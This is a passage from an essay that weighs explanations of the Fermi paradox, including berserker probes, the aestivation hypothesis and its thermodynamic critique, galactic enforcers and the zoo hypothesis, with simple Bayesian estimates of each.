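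Earth's survival also counts somewhat against the hypothesis. Our air has contained oxygen for about two billion years, and anyone with good telescopes could have guessed that something lived here. Hunters who feared future rivals had plenty of time to act. They may instead wait for radio signals, but ours have been travelling for only about a century, so even an attack at nearly the speed of light could have reached us by now only from within about 50 light-years. Our survival since the invention of radio is therefore little evidence about hunters farther away.

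The berserker hypothesis, named after Fred Saberhagen's novels about killer machines, assumes even less about other civilizations. Under this hypothesis, some civilization once built self-copying probes that destroy others, either on purpose or through a fault. Brin, who called them deadly probes, pointed out that this has to happen only once to determine the state of the whole Galaxy. He supposed that the victims die soon after they discover radio.

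Our survival is hard to explain if such machines exist. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, probes are so easy to spread everywhere that the machines would overlook very few civilizations. Those few would live at remote times or in peculiar places, and we don't seem to. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) analysed the scenario with game theory and found that even berserkers that copy themselves slowly would very likely have reached us already.

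The berserker hypothesis is consistent with our survival if the machines are already here and waiting for us to do something more threatening, such as launching self-copying probes. But they would then be acting as police, with a harsher penalty. To explain both the silence and our existence, the hypothesis has to assume that the machines respond to something every expansionist civilization does and we haven't yet done. That assumption makes it a good deal less likely than the bare idea of killing machines.

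### Waiting for a colder universe

To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, as some animals do. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose that old civilizations have already spread through space and are now asleep, waiting for the universe to cool. Their reason comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Computers have to erase bits to correct errors, so a long computation can't avoid erasure completely. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvins. In roughly 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its lowest effective temperature, about 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvins, and the same energy would then erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits. By this reckoning,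 the mass of the Earth could power more computing then than the observable universe could now.

The proposal requires civilizations that arose early, spread widely, solved their internal conflicts and can hold their territory. It doesn't require them to share final values, because more computing would help with most goals. A civilization that wanted happy minds and one that wanted knowledge could both decide to wait. They would need to be patient, though a mind that switched itself off wouldn't experience the delay.

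Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković admit that one impatient civilization, or one group within it, would undermine the aestivation explanation. They respond that a sleeping civilization would want guards to protect its resources, and the guards might ban anyone else from launching self-copying probes. Aestivation therefore provides a motive for policing, but it explains the silence only if the policing happens.

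Unlike most explanations of this kind, the aestivation hypothesis makes predictions about the sky. Sleeping civilizations could let the stars burn, because a typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into radiation over its life. But they might prevent the heaviest stars from forming, since these collapse into black holes and trap ordinary matter. If they valued all kinds of mass, they might also steer galaxies away from collisions. Diverting one galaxy over a billion years would give off as much light as 500 trillion Suns. Astronomers have seen nothing like it, which is evidence against nearby sleeping civilizations that want to save all the mass they can.

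The proposal's weakest part is its physics. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that a civilization doesn't have to dump its waste heat into the background radiation. The resource it uses up is imbalance, such as the temperature difference between a hot object and a cold one. An engine running between the two can power the erasing of errors and push the resulting disorder into the colder object until their temperatures match. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far out of balance the objects were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky, so waiting gains nothing.

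On this account, waiting would make sense only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every imbalance within it. The present universe, full of hot stars and cold space, is nowhere near that state. Until then, the cooling of the background radiation is an extra reason to take over matter, because even lukewarm, inert material could help wall off some of that radiation for later use.

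Bennett and colleagues built their own model because the original paper didn't specify one, and they warn that a more realistic treatment of cosmic expansion could change both sides' conclusions. But Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his argument fairly, and their objection removes the main reason to sleep. A civilization that wants computing power should spread and start computing, so expansion is again the default and the silence is as puzzling as before.

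### What an enforcer takes away from convergence

An enforcer has to act early, reach everywhere and leave no trace, but this requires far fewer coincidences than a thousand civilizations separately deciding to stay quiet. Suppose the first civilization has a one in ten chance of wanting a quiet sky, an even chance of a long enough head start, an even chance of reaching and holding everything, and a one in five chance of leaving no trace we would have noticed. The probability of policing is then one in 200. By comparison, 1,000 independent civilizations that were each 99 percent likely to stay quiet had only a one in 23,000 chance of all doing so. Independent agreement becomes the more likely explanation only if each civilization is more than about 99.5 percent likely to stay quiet.

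A single cause that gave every advanced mind the same values would escape this comparison, since those decisions wouldn't be independent. Enforcement still weakens the case for it. Let e be the chance that something other than shared values would keep a thousand civilizations quiet, and r the probability that civilizations are rare. The silence then favours restraint over default expansion by about

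1 / (r + (1 − r)e)

This is at most 1/e, however common civilizations are. The table uses the worked example again, in which restraint started at 10 percent.

| Chance of another cause (e) | Restraint, if rarity starts at 0.7 | If rarity starts at 0.01 | If civilizations are certainly common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7% | 92% | Practically 100% |
| 0.5% | 13.7% | 88% | 96% |
| 5% | 13.4% | 65% | 69% |
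| 20% | 12.8% | 35% | 36% |

Zoos and police hardly change the result for someone who thinks civilizations are probably rare. They matter most to people who are confident that the Galaxy is full and would otherwise be nearly certain of shared values. A 5 percent chance that the silence has some other cause lowers that near certainty to about two in three. Under SIA, the same chance lowers the probability of restraint from 98 to 68 percent, provided that the other cause lets civilizations reach our stage.

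### When hiding makes a hypothesis untestable

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch think that continued exploration could show within about fifty years whether aliens are hiding from us, as the zoo hypothesis proposes, or the galaxy is empty. They point out that a zoo would have to conceal many inhabited planets, the waste heat of their industries, and debris from spacefaring civilizations. The more civilizations there have been, the more of this debris should have drifted into the Solar System.

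When a search finds nothing, someone can reply that the aliens must hide better than we thought. This is a problem because no search can change the relative odds of perfectly hidden aliens and an empty galaxy. As a possible example, Bennett and colleagues mention that a powerful civilization might store most of the universe's mass as dark matter until it wanted to use it. Dark matter would look the same to us whether a civilization had stored it or it occurred naturally.

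Perfect hiding should also start out less likely than hiding in general. Suppose you give the zoo hypothesis a probability of 50 percent, with 40 for a flawed zoo and 10 for a perfect one. Suppose also that fifty years of exploration has a 90 percent chance of exposing a flawed zoo, but finds nothing. The probability of a flawed zoo then drops to about 6 percent and that of a perfect one rises to about 16, so the total falls from 50 to about 22. Most of the remaining probability is for the perfect zoo, which no search could refute, so the hypothesis's survival shouldn't count as a success.

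Humans could also test the policing explanation by launching self-copying probes. If the probes spread for thousands of years without interference, we could be fairly sure that nobody was enforcing a ban on them. But if somebody is enforcing one, the launch could provoke them to act against us.
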